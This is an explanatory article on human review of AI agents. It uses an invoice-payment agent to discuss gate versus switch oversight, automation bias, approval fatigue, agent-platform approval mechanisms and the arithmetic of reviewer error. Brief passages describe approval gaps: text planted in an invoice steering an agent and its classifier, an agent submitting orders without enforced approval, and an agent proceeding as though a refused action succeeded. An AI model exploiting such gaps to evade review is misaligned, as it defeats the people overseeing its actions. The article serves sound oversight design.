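# Human-in-the-Loop Review of AI: Checking Accuracy, Approving Outputs, Correcting Errors and Authorizing Actions

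## What it means to put a person in the loop

Human-in-the-loop review means halting an AI system at set points so that a person can check its output or decide whether it may continue. Banks, hospitals, courts and software teams all use versions of it, but the arrangements differ considerably. An organisation that claims to have "a human in the loop" could mean that the system waits for a person's approval, that it runs on its own unless a person stops it, or that a person just gets a copy of the result.

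The accounts department of an imaginary company receives several hundred supplier invoices a week and has passed most of the work to an AI agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe such agents as systems, typically built on large language models (the technology behind chatbots), that carry out many steps without a person programming or directing each one. This agent opens each invoice, reads the supplier, amount and bank account, and looks for the matching purchase order. It drafts a reply to the supplier that either confirms a payment date or queries a discrepancy. Then it enters a payment in the company's banking software, but no money moves until a clerk releases the payment. The clerk's role can be any of six tasks, from checking a figure to permitting the transfer, and for all of them she needs to know what the workflow is for and what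 to compare its output with.

Whoever designs or commissions a workflow sets its objective. In this company, the finance director decided that the workflow should pay valid invoices in full and on time, with fewer staff hours. The clerk had no say in that objective, and her review does not extend to it. The company asks her to check whether this payment is right, but not whether sixty days is a decent time to keep a small supplier waiting.

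The reference standard is whatever she compares an output with. For the amount, it is the purchase order and the delivery note. For the payment date, it is the company's payment rules, and for the tone of a letter, it is mostly her own judgment. Some standards leave less room for disagreement than others. Anyone would see that a payment of 4,180 euros against an order for 1,480 is wrong, but two clerks may disagree about whether a letter is rude.

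### Gates and switches

A person is in the loop when the process cannot produce its output, or act, unless they do something. A person is on the loop when the process runs without them but they can stop or change it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the difference is causal and that the spatial terms "in" and "on" hide this. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

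Under their definitions, a person is in the loop of a decision process if and only if no run of the process can effectively generate an output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if and only if every default run, meaning a run in which nobody outside the process steps in, generates an output, and the person can prevent, modify or override that output or change the process itself. In practice, the test is to remove the person and check whether the process still generates an output.

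Suppose the clerk is ill on Tuesday. The agent keeps preparing payments, but none can leave the account without her approval, so they pile up in the banking software. By Thursday suppliers are calling to ask where their money is. The replies work differently. Each draft waits in an outbox for thirty minutes, then goes out unless she stops it. On Tuesday all the replies go out, including one that rejects a valid invoice because the agent misread an order number.

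A wrong payment goes out only if the clerk releases it, whereas a wrong reply goes out unless she stops it. She may do nothing because she read the draft and agreed with it, or because she was on the phone, and the outbox doesn't show which. Baum and Laux accept that a person who watches and decides not to step in makes no causal difference to that reply, but they say she is not idle, since she would have stopped a defective one. A sign-off that the process requires, by contrast, is a gate, even if it has become routine.

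An influential scale published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000 makes this break hard to see because it ranks systems by how much authority the machine has. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion, then goes ahead if they don't. On the scale, this is one more increment, but Baum and Laux hold that the human's role changes in kind between the two levels. The clerk's sick day supports their view, because with nobody there to respond, a level-five system would wait and a level-six system would act.

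A gate is not necessarily safer than a switch. Someone who must click "approve" on every item, and does so without thinking, still counts as in the loop. Baum and Laux say that such a person is not overseeing anything just by being there, and that a well-prepared person on the loop may give better protection. Too little time can make either role ineffective. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argues for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, has examples of both from missile defence. Israel's Iron Dome had a gate, but the operator received a recommended response and had to decide almost at once whether to give the command to fire. Sources disagree about C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. A US Army publication described a human operator certifying the target, which would be a gate, while the military writer Peter W. Singer described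 only a veto, with half a second to use it. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the person on the loop was effectively out of it.

The statement that there is a human in the loop is also incomplete unless it names the step, because a person's role can differ within one process. Suppose the finance director lets payments under 200 euros go out without a release. For invoice payment as a whole, the clerk is then neither in the loop, since some payments go out without her, nor on it, since others still need her release. Her role has to be described separately for each group. She is a gate for the larger payments, and for the smaller ones she is a switch if she has some way to stop a payment and has no role otherwise. Baum and Laux give the example of a car whose driver must confirm each lane change, can override the choice of route, and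 cannot react in time to the emergency braking.

The 200-euro limit is a kind of human control. Baum and Laux call control anticipatory when a person sets the bounds in advance and revises them in light of what the system does, and asynchronous when a person reviews the records afterwards, as an auditor might every Friday. Both kinds can improve next week's payments but can't change one that has already gone out. To change a payment, someone has to be able to act before the output takes effect.

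A person's position in the loop does not determine how she reaches her judgment. The clerk may open the supplier's invoice and the purchase order, two documents that the agent did not write. Or she may read the agent's one-line note that the amount and the order match, in which case she is comparing the agent's work with the agent's own account of it. Her click is required either way. But Baum and Laux point out that a person's value as an independent check often depends on whether she forms her judgment independently of the system or through its output.

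### Where the phrase comes from

Three lines of practice fed into the expression, and they meant different things by it.

In aviation and plant control, the person in the loop was an operator supervising a machine that could sense and act by itself. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) describe a diagram by Thomas Sheridan and colleagues, in which a control circuit runs out to a human and back, as perhaps one of the earliest such loops. In the debate over weapons, the phrase came to indicate who decides to fire. Human Rights Watch sorted robotic weapons into those that deliver force only on a human command (in the loop), those that a human operator can override (on the loop) and those that need no human input (out of the loop). In machine learning, according to *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (2024), the human has typically either labeled training data, often the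 examples on which the model's predictions are least certain, or supplied expert knowledge.

The machine-learning sense of "human in the loop" is the most likely to mislead. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) gives the example of a spam filter, where anyone who marks an email as spam is one of many humans in the loop. That click may help the filter with later emails, but it comes after this one has reached the inbox. In this sense, a developer can truthfully report thousands of people in the loop even if nobody checks a single output before it takes effect. Wilson and colleagues advise readers to ask whether the phrase refers to training or to making decisions and, if it refers to decisions, what effect the person has. Mitchell and colleagues think that all three senses of the phrase now apply to the user of an AI agent. The user is there to prevent harm and to authorize important actions, and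 their clicks may also become training data.

Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the loop metaphor for decision systems. A control loop carries information one way and instructions back the other, and they find no such return path in most systems that score, rank or decide. They add that in everyday use, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means passing on information, normally without expecting the colleague to do anything. If the clerk merely received a list each evening of the payments made that day, she would be in the loop in this sense but have no power over any of them. Their objection to the metaphor is a little too strong for the invoice workflow, where a rejected draft can go back to the agent with a comment and return corrected. But they are right to object that the phrase is vague, which lets a vendor or an agency suggest safety without describing any. They call this "humanwashing",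 after greenwashing.

### Automation bias, approval fatigue and lost skill

A person can let an error through even at a real approval gate with the right documents open. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Suppose an invoice carries a bank account number that differs from the one on file, but the AI agent has marked it "matched". The clerk sees both numbers and releases the payment anyway because the agent is usually right. The EU's AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, uses the term more loosely, for a possible tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. Under that wording, the clerk could show the bias even if she had no number on file to compare with the invoice.

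Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many approval requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it among users of the company's programming agent, which by default asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Automation bias can affect even the first output a person reviews, so a company that cuts the number of requests may relieve the fatigue without reducing the bias. Mitchell and colleagues also describe how fatigue could reinforce itself if a developer treats approvals as a mark of success when training the next version, because approvals from tired reviewers would reward plans that are easy to approve without close attention.

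In both cases the person could have caught the error, but *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automation can produce a supervisor who is unable to. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about operators in process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers may regard the operator as unreliable and try to automate the whole job. They then leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

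Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An operator who once ran the plant by hand but has since only watched it may now be inexperienced. The knowledge needed to diagnose faults also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they develop this knowledge only by acting and seeing the results. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported some concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

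Bainbridge, drawing on vigilance research, wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for only about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A worse problem is that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the computer makes the decisions because human judgment is not good enough, it is hard to see what basis the human has for judging them.

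Not all of the argument applies to the clerk. An unreleased payment can wait while she thinks, whereas a chemical process keeps moving. For most invoices she has a purchase order to check against, so she can judge a single payment well even if the agent would process three hundred in the same time. The point about losing skill applies almost unchanged. In two years of releasing payments, she has not matched an invoice by hand or called a supplier about an odd bank account, and the colleague who joined last spring has never done either.

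Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in general and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They respond to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, often in the middle of a long plan. This response is more convincing for a programmer approving the fortieth command in a plan she has lost track of than for a clerk with the order in front of her.

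Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that sounded laughable, giving them practice on a simulator. The clerk could match a few dozen invoices a month without the agent. That would take some of the hours the company hoped to save, and the better the agent, the harder that time is to justify to a finance director. But a clerk whose agent seldom fails gets the least practice from her ordinary work, and Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training their operators.

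## The six tasks a reviewer performs

The skills a reviewer needs to practise depend on which tasks the company has assigned her. She may check that a figure is accurate, approve a draft, correct an error, settle an exception, confirm that somebody followed a rule, or authorize an action. A single invoice can require all six. If the software has only an "approve" button, nobody can tell afterwards which of these tasks she did.

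*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer's work as a loop. The reviewer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides whether to intervene, and does so if needed. To monitor well, she needs the right information and must notice the part that matters and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs the authority and skill to act, and a remedy that is still available. The six tasks tend to fail at different points in this loop.

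Suppose that a supplier of cardboard boxes has sent an invoice for 1,480 euros, and that the agent has read it as 4,180.

### Accuracy check

The agent has extracted the supplier, order number, amount, due date and bank account from an invoice. The clerk compares these fields with the invoice, the purchase order and the delivery note. She can accept them all, mark a field as wrong or, if the documents differ on how many boxes arrived, ask the warehouse. In this case, she marks the amount as wrong. The record should state which fields she checked against which documents and what she found, because her initials alone would not show whether she had checked the bank account.

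The typical failure is an omission. Suppose the agent never read the invoice's second page, which grants a credit of 120 euros for damaged boxes. Every field in the row could match the first page, and the company would still overpay. To find the credit, she has to work out from the invoice what the row should contain, rather than look up each of the row's figures on the invoice.

Auditors call doing the work again "re-performance", and it is too slow to do for every invoice. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) adapts the American committee's 2013 internal control framework. According to UWCISA (2026), a blog on assurance, the guidance covers approaches from full re-performance for high-risk work to sampling for lower-risk work.

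### Output approval

The agent has also drafted a polite letter complaining that the supplier billed 4,180 euros for a 1,480-euro order. Ordinary replies go out after thirty minutes unless the clerk stops them, but suppose the company now holds any letter that disputes an invoice until she approves it.

The reviewer decides whether the company can send the draft by checking its facts against the invoice and the payment rules and judging the tone herself. She can approve the draft, edit it, return it with a comment or discard it. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, gives the example of an edit that changes an email's recipient before it goes out. The record should keep the exact version she approved, because otherwise a later edit could go out under her approval.

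This letter is courteous and grammatical, but it wrongly accuses a supplier of overcharging because the agent misread a number. The reviewer can't detect that error from the style. The typical mistake is to approve the whole letter because it reads well, including a sentence the reviewer only skimmed.

### Error correction

The clerk only had to see that two numbers differed to spot the error, but to correct it she has to know which one is right and where else the wrong one has gone. The 4,180 figure is in the payment entry and the letter, and probably in the tax calculation too.

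She can type in the right amount herself or reject the entry with an explanation and let the agent redo it. Editing is faster. Rejecting gives the agent a chance to fix everything that depended on the amount, but then she has a new version to check. Either way, the record should show the old value, the new value, who changed it and why.

Corrections typically fail by leaving a copy of the old error in place or by adding a new one. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies and biases. The Amazon Web Services guide *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* shows how this could happen in software that books holidays. An employee asks for three days off, and the agent checks the request against a balance of five days before returning it to the employee for review. If the employee then changes the three to 100, the agent does not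 check again, so the application that processes the request has to catch the error. In the same design, if a clerk typed 14,800 instead of 1,480, the agent would already have compared the invoice with the order.

### Exception review

The box supplier's next invoice is for 2,350 euros and has no purchase order, because a warehouse manager ordered the boxes by phone. A rule stops it from being processed automatically, and the clerk receives the invoice with the reason.

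The reviewer has no order to compare the invoice with, so she asks the warehouse manager, looks for a delivery note and checks how the company handled similar cases. She can accept the invoice, reject it, pay the undisputed part, ask for more information or pass the case to the finance director. Her reasons matter more in this record than in the others, because a colleague may treat the decision as a precedent.

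An agent can also refer an exception to a person by asking a question. In Anthropic's toolkit for developers, the company's model Claude writes the question and offers two to four answers. Developers have to add a free-text field themselves if they want people to be able to give a different answer. Without one, a clerk who is asked whether to book boxes under packaging or office supplies can't answer that the boxes never arrived.

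The worst exceptions are those that never reach her. The agent might match the 2,350 euros to an old order for a similar sum and carry on. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a security guideline, recommends using fixed rules to decide which actions need review. A language model could help decide, but it should not make the final decision if it has read the same untrusted material as the agent, because text planted in an invoice could cause both to classify the payment as routine.

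### Compliance confirmation

The corrected invoice for 1,480 euros also gives a new bank account. Before anyone pays into a new account, the company requires an employee to call the supplier on the number already on file. The clerk receives a note of the call and checks it against that requirement.

The reviewer may be quite sure that the account is genuine and still have to refuse because nobody made the required call. She can confirm, refuse, or ask someone with the authority to waive the rule. Editing the form is not a legitimate response, because filling it in doesn't mean the call took place.

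Much of the purpose of this task is to create a record. EY, the accounting firm, observes that many organisations can control a final output but can't consistently show how they arrived at it, including the model's output, the human review and any exceptions. The note here should include who called the supplier, when, and on which number, not just a tick next to "supplier called".

Compliance checks typically fail when someone follows the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. For example, a colleague makes the required call to a supplier, but dials the number printed on the new invoice. If a fraudster sent the invoice, the fraudster answers the phone. The clerk reviewing the record still confirms "Supplier called: yes" because the colleague did make a call.

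### Authorization of an action

Even if the amount is now right and the account is genuine, the clerk still has to decide whether 1,480 euros should leave the company's account today, because an accurate payment that follows every rule can still be wrong to make. She compares the proposed transfer's payee, account, amount and date with the approved invoice. She also considers what the invoice doesn't show, such as whether the company has already paid it or whether she has the authority to release this much.

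A reviewer authorizing a payment can release, reject, hold or escalate it. AWS would log her identity, the times of the request and her response, the operation, the decision and any escalation. An auditor could see from the two times, for instance, that she released forty payments, each within a few seconds of the request.

The typical failure is to authorize a description of the action instead of the action itself. If the prompt reads "Pay box supplier?", the reviewer may never see the account number. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* advises developers to show exactly what an action will do, but its sample code for expense approvals shows how easily they could get this wrong. The sample sets the amount in the list of pending approvals to zero, with a comment that the real figure should come from the workflow. Its approve button gives the approver's name as "admin", whoever clicks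 it. If a developer copied the code unchanged, every expense would appear under the heading "$0", with the true sum only in the text below, and the log would list "admin" as the approver each time.

### What can still be undone

Most of the clerk's mistakes are easy to correct until the payment leaves. She can recheck a figure or re-edit a draft. After the letter is sent, she can apologise for the accusation but can't take it back. Once the money has gone, the company may have to ask the recipient to return it. An honest supplier would probably do so, but a fraudster would not. If she discovers only then that nobody made the required call, she can record the breach, but her confirmation can no longer protect the payment.

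*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes a range of authority that a company can give an agent, from making recommendations, to taking reversible actions with approval, to making changes directly. The invoice agent's authority varies by step, so the company has to decide what to review at each step. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, calls for human approval at significant points, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. Fintech News Singapore reports that IMDA cites payments as an example of an irreversible action.

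Software can make some actions easier to reverse. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on managing the risks of agents, describe a Google Cloud proposal to bundle an agent's actions into chunks that a person can undo as a unit. This could work well for the entries in the company's own accounts, but it would not retrieve money from another bank. Scheduling the transfer for the next morning is simpler and gives the clerk an afternoon to change her mind.

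Waiting can also do harm, so somebody has to decide what happens when the reviewer doesn't respond. AWS recommends passing the request to a second person and, if nobody answers in time, defaulting to a safe option, usually blocking the action. Cloudflare's sample sends a reminder after four hours, alerts a manager after 24 hours and times out after seven days. Blocking is a sensible default for the box payment, because a late payment is easier to fix than a stolen one, but it would be a poor default for a payment needed to keep the electricity on.

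### How agent platforms ask for approval

Most current platforms for building agents handle approval in basically the same way. The developer marks certain tools (functions the agent can call to act on other systems) as needing approval. As OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes it, when the agent calls one of these tools, the run pauses and saves its state instead of carrying out the call. The application collects the reviewer's decision, and the same run continues from where it stopped, possibly days later.

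A pause does not guarantee that a person decides. OpenAI allows "a person or policy" to do so, and one of its code samples approves every pending request without asking anyone. A system may also tell an agent to get a person's approval without enforcing that requirement. Oracle's *Interrupts & human-in-the-loop* has a purchasing agent whose instructions tell it always to request human approval before submitting an order, but the function that submits the order, as written in the example, does not check for approval. By Baum and Laux's test, this is weaker than a gate, because the order could go out without anyone approving it if the model did not follow its instructions.

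AWS offers developers two ways to involve the user. With plain confirmation, the user sees the proposed action and its details and can only accept or reject it, and the agent carries it out if accepted. With return of control, the agent passes the prepared action to the application, which can show it as an editable form and then carries it out itself. If the clerk sees 4,180 instead of 1,480, she has to reject the payment and start again under plain confirmation, but can correct the amount and submit it under return of control. Return of control takes more work to build, and the agent's earlier check doesn't cover her edit.

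Other platforms give reviewers additional ways to respond. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* describes decisions that a person can apply to all later calls of the same tool during a run, and Anthropic lets people steer the agent as well as stop it.

| Platform | What the person can do |
|---|---|
| AWS, plain confirmation | Confirm or reject |
| AWS, return of control | Edit the details before the application acts |
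| OpenAI | Approve or reject, once or for the rest of the run; add a message when rejecting |
| LangChain | Approve, edit, reject with feedback, or answer in place of the tool |
| Anthropic | Approve, approve with changes, approve and remember, reject, suggest an alternative, or redirect the agent |

LangChain warns developers not to use its "respond" option to refuse an action, because the model treats the reply as the result of a successful call. If the clerk used it to write "do not pay this", the payment would not go out, but the agent could proceed as though it had. LangChain also advises making only small edits, because large ones may lead the model to reconsider its approach and run the tool more than once.

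Some errors can occur when a paused run resumes. LangChain lets developers pause only the calls that meet a condition, and it evaluates the condition again on resuming. Suppose the clerk reviews payments above 200 euros, and one for 350 is waiting. The finance director raises the limit to 500. The clerk then rejects the payment, but it no longer meets the condition for review, so the software discards her answer and makes the payment. LangChain tells developers that the condition must give the same result both times. When a person answers several requests together and one answer is invalid, the other actions may run while the software still lists them as pending. Answering them again runs them twice, so a payment could be made twice.

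Standing approvals save time by letting a reviewer approve later actions in advance. If the clerk chooses "always approve" on a courier's bill for 90 euros, OpenAI's option approves every later call to the payment tool in that run, whatever the amount or payee. AWS recommends limiting such permissions to a specific command, resource or pattern of details, and excluding riskier actions or asking again at intervals. If the permission covered only payments of up to 90 euros to this courier's account on file, the clerk would still review every other payment.

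#### Approving a plan or each step

A person can also approve a plan before the agent begins. In the plan mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude examines the files and proposes changes, normally without editing the source code. The user can then approve the plan and let the agent work with automatic checks, approve it but review each edit, or ask for more planning. The user can also rewrite the plan before accepting it.

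The clerk's agent might plan to pay 62 invoices on Monday for a total of 91,300 euros. She could notice that this would leave too little for Friday's wages, which she would be unlikely to see while releasing the payments one at a time. But she couldn't tell from the plan that the agent would misread the nineteenth invoice. She might catch that if she approved each payment, but she would be interrupted 62 times. She could instead approve the total and then release only the payments above 2,000 euros herself. Anthropic's option of approving a plan and still reviewing each edit is a stricter version of this.

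Claude Code has moved away from asking for approval at each step. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced automated permission decisions as a preview in March 2026 and made them available to all users in July. In current versions, most interactive sessions start in this mode. A second model reviews actions before they run and blocks some, including those that appear to go beyond the request. Users can still set rules that force a prompt, but they do not review actions that the second model allows without one. Anthropic says the mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

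Some programmers go further and design a cycle of work that an agent repeats until it reaches a defined end, such as success, a block or an exhausted budget. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) examined fifty such designs in a public library and found only one that relied mainly on a human checkpoint. Half relied mainly on deterministic checks, such as whether a program finished without an error. These checks suit code better than invoices, because no automatic test can establish whether the company wanted the boxes.

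Approval can also depend on how somebody starts the agent. Glean, whose product runs agents inside workplace software, shows confirmations only during interactive sessions in its web app. For scheduled and background agents, it instead limits which changes they can make. If a company tested its invoice agent interactively on such a platform and then scheduled it to run overnight, the clerk would no longer get confirmations, even though her instructions were the same.

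### Single outputs, later samples and the whole system

In all six tasks, the reviewer looks at one case and can still affect what happens to it. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight and argue that it often needs at least two other layers of oversight. In the systemic layer, people watch the system across many cases and change the model, the task or the organisation to prevent future harm. In the compliance layer, people enforce legal and contractual obligations. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct an AI-written report for one patient, while a system designer watches for a decline in the model's performance and eventually retrains the model. A compliance officer could order the retraining based on patient reports.

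Sampling after the fact belongs mainly to the systemic layer. Suppose the agent handled 1,400 invoices in October. In November an internal auditor picks 70 at random, redoes the matching from the original documents and finds seven wrong payments, six of them to suppliers who print the order number at the foot of the page. The clerk caught several errors of this kind in October, but each looked like an isolated slip. The sample gives the finance director a reason to change how the agent reads the page and a rough estimate of how many of the other 1,330 invoices were paid wrongly.

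Other faults show up only across many cases. The agent might pay large suppliers after 20 days and small ones after 58. Every payment would meet the company's 60-day limit, so the clerk would have no reason to stop one. Gaube and colleagues give fairness between groups as an example of something to monitor across many decisions.

The auditor can sample the clerk's work too. IMDA wants organisations to audit human oversight regularly, and AWS suggests checking approval records for signs of fatigue. The sample must include cases the clerk approved as well as those she changed, because the errors she missed are among the approvals.

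The layers describe roles, so one person can work in more than one. A radiologist who overrides a wrong result and reports the pattern to the developers corrects one case and helps to change the system. The compliance layer is harder to separate from the others. Gaube and colleagues define it as monitoring in real time, yet their officer who orders retraining changes future outputs, much like someone in the systemic layer. The clerk who confirms that a colleague called the supplier is checking a rule, but by their description her check belongs in the real-time layer because she can still stop the payment.

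### When corrections become training data

A correction can improve the agent's later work in two ways. The first is by sending the agent a message. OpenAI's software can pass the reason for a rejection to the model, and LangChain's adds a note when a reviewer has replaced a tool call. The message may change what the agent does in the rest of the run, but it does not change the model.

In the second, the company keeps the corrections and uses them for training. AWS lists continuous learning from feedback as a benefit of human involvement, and Gaube and colleagues include retraining among the interventions available at the systemic layer. For each invoice, the company might store the document, the agent's answer and the clerk's final version. It could then train the model to produce her version from similar documents. Answers she left unchanged would serve as examples of correct work.

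Her mistakes would also go into the training data. Suppose she wrongly believes that the company does not pay delivery charges, and removes 35 euros from each of forty invoices. The company can correct the resulting underpayment of 1,400 euros. But if it trains the next version of the agent on her corrections, that version may start removing delivery charges from every supplier's invoices.

The new error would also be harder to find. Before the retraining, the agent and the clerk disagreed forty times, and anyone reading the log could have asked why. Afterwards they would agree, so the clerk would leave a larger share of answers unchanged and the new version would look like an improvement.

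People can draw the wrong lesson from even a correct decision if nobody records the reason for it. The clerk might reject a valid payment because the account is short of money that day, or reword a letter because she prefers her own phrasing. In the data, both could look like errors by the agent. An approval she gave without reading would look the same as one she gave after checking every figure.

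As a safeguard, a second person could redo some of her corrections from the original documents before they go into training. The company also needs a test that doesn't depend on her opinion. It could set aside a few hundred invoices that somebody else has matched by hand, keep them out of the training data and run each new version on them. A version that had learned to remove delivery charges would then do worse than the one it was replacing.

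## How much error a review can remove: the arithmetic

The effect of a review on accuracy depends on three rates and on what happens to the outputs the reviewer stops. The error rate, e, is the share of AI outputs that are wrong before review. The catch rate, c, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops. The false rejection rate, f, is the share of acceptable outputs that the reviewer wrongly stops or changes.

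Suppose the invoice agent prepares 10,000 payment entries and 4% of them are wrong. The clerk reviews them all and stops 70% of the wrong entries, but also 5% of the good ones. These numbers are made up to keep the sums simple, though experiments have measured real catch rates. Of the 400 wrong entries, she catches 280 and passes 120. Of the 9,600 good entries, she stops 480. In total she stops 760 entries, and almost two-thirds of them were correct.

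### What happens to a stopped output

If someone redoes every stopped entry correctly, the only errors left are the 120 that the clerk passed, and accuracy rises from 96% to 98.8%. The remaining error rate, e(1 − c), doesn't depend on f, because false rejections add work but no errors. At six minutes each, redoing 480 good entries would take 48 hours.

This describes an accuracy check reasonably well, because the purchase order settles what the amount should be. It fits less well for an exception with no purchase order, where the clerk may overrule the agent when the agent is right. In the worst case, she corrects every wrong entry she catches but replaces every correct entry she stops with a wrong one. She removes 280 errors and adds 480, which leaves 600 wrong entries. Accuracy falls from 96% without review to 94% with it.

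For each output, this kind of review removes ec errors on average and adds (1 − e)f. It improves accuracy only if

ec > (1 − e)f

or, dividing both sides by ef,

**c/f > (1 − e)/e**

The right-hand side is the number of good outputs for every wrong one, which is 24 when e is 4%. The clerk's ratio of c to f is only 14. Catching more errors would not be enough, because even a catch rate of 100% would raise the ratio to just 20. She has to stop fewer good entries. With a catch rate of 70%, her false rejection rate would have to be below 2.9%.

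Most real reviews fall between these two cases. If the clerk spoils a fraction g of the good entries she stops, the right-hand side becomes g(1 − e)/e. At an error rate of 4%, she breaks even if she spoils 58% of those good entries, so a clerk who usually looks at the order before typing will remove more errors than she adds.

Now suppose the company buys a better agent, which gets 0.4% of entries wrong, and the clerk's two rates stay the same.

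| Out of 10,000 entries | Agent wrong on 4% | Agent wrong on 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 400 | 40 |
| Wrong entries caught | 280 | 28 |
| Wrong entries passed | 120 | 12 |
| Good entries stopped | 480 | 498 |
| Wrong after review, if every stopped entry is redone correctly | 120 | 12 |
| Wrong after review, if every good entry stopped becomes a wrong one | 600 | 510 |

There are now 249 good entries for every wrong one, so in the worst case c/f must exceed 249 for review to reduce errors. A clerk who catches 70% of errors could wrongly stop no more than about one good entry in 356. At her present rates, errors would rise from 40 to 510 in the worst case. She now reduces errors only if she spoils fewer than 6% of the good entries she stops. Even if she spoils none, only one in nineteen of her rejections is of a real error, compared with more than one in three before. A colleague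 who has to redo the entries might reasonably stop taking her rejections seriously.

The share of decisions the clerk gets right is a poor measure of her work. With the first agent, she decides correctly on 9,400 of 10,000 entries, or 94%, but a colleague who approved everything without reading it would score 96%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about automated checkers. It recommends measuring how often a checker accepts actual errors, because a checker can accept a large share of them and still have high overall accuracy.

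They also calculate the chance that an error gets past two checks by multiplying the first check's miss rate by the second's miss rate on the errors the first one missed. If two clerks each miss 30% of errors independently, 9% get past both, or 36 of the 400. But the errors the first clerk misses are likely to be the hard ones. If the second clerk misses 80% of those, 96 errors get through. Wang and colleagues expect this overlap when both checks use the same inputs. A second clerk who phones the warehouse may therefore catch more of the remaining errors than one who rereads the same invoice.

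### Sensitivity and readiness to reject

The calculations so far assume that the clerk can change c and f independently. Signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use for yes-or-no judgments, explains why this is hard. The clerk feels some degree of suspicion about each entry and rejects it when her suspicion passes a certain level. Wrong entries tend to arouse more suspicion than good ones, but the two groups overlap because some errors look ordinary and some valid invoices look odd.

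*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes two quantities, sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell the two groups apart. The criterion is the point at which they decide to say yes, which in a review determines how readily the reviewer rejects. If the clerk rejects more readily, she catches more errors but also stops more good entries. To catch more errors without stopping more good ones, she needs greater sensitivity.

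In the standard version of the theory, suspicion follows a bell curve for good entries and another of the same width for wrong ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations:

d′ = z(c) − z(f)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. For the clerk, z(70%) is 0.52 and z(5%) is −1.64, so her d′ is about 2.17.

A more accurate AI needs a more discerning reviewer. With the first agent, the clerk could break even in the worst case by rejecting less readily. At a false rejection rate of 2.4%, she would still catch about 58% of errors. With the second, more accurate agent, she would break even only at a false rejection rate of about 0.055%, where she would catch 14% of errors, or five or six out of 40. To break even while still catching 70%, she would need a d′ of about 3.3.

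A company can try to raise sensitivity by changing what the reviewer sees. Gaube and colleagues, who treat the monitoring of AI as signal detection, say the things that stop people from noticing a cue include poorly designed interfaces, too little time, lapses of attention, weak motivation and gaps in training. Putting the purchase order next to the agent's entry might help the clerk tell good entries from bad. A stern memo about recent mistakes is more likely to make her reject more entries of both kinds.

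Other researchers have applied the theory to the same kind of work. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use it to analyse how people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which participants, much like the clerk, confirmed or rejected information that an AI had extracted.

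### Why people miss rare errors

The clerk's catch rate probably wouldn't stay at 70% with the better agent. People who search for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first examined the effect, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% as they cut the share of cases containing a target from 50% to 1%.

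Caruso and colleagues combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications, with tasks ranging from finding a letter on a screen to searching medical images and luggage. When targets were rare, people became much less ready to report one, with an average shift in the criterion of 1.8 standard deviations. Sensitivity showed no reliable change. People could apparently still distinguish targets from non-targets, but they demanded more evidence before reporting one.

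If a missed error and a false rejection do equal harm, a reviewer should demand more evidence as errors become rarer, for the same reason that the inequality becomes harder to satisfy. So the higher miss rate is not simply carelessness. It becomes a problem when a miss does much more harm than a false rejection, as in airport screening, where stopping a harmless bag delays its owner by only a few minutes. Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that the effect also appears in trained radiologists and airport screeners, and that researchers have found it hard to eliminate.

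The effect is likely to be smaller in an accounts department. The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies may overestimate the effect, and this could apply to the clerk, who seldom learns whether an approval was correct. In some classification tasks without feedback, people even shifted the other way and counted more things as belonging to the rare category.

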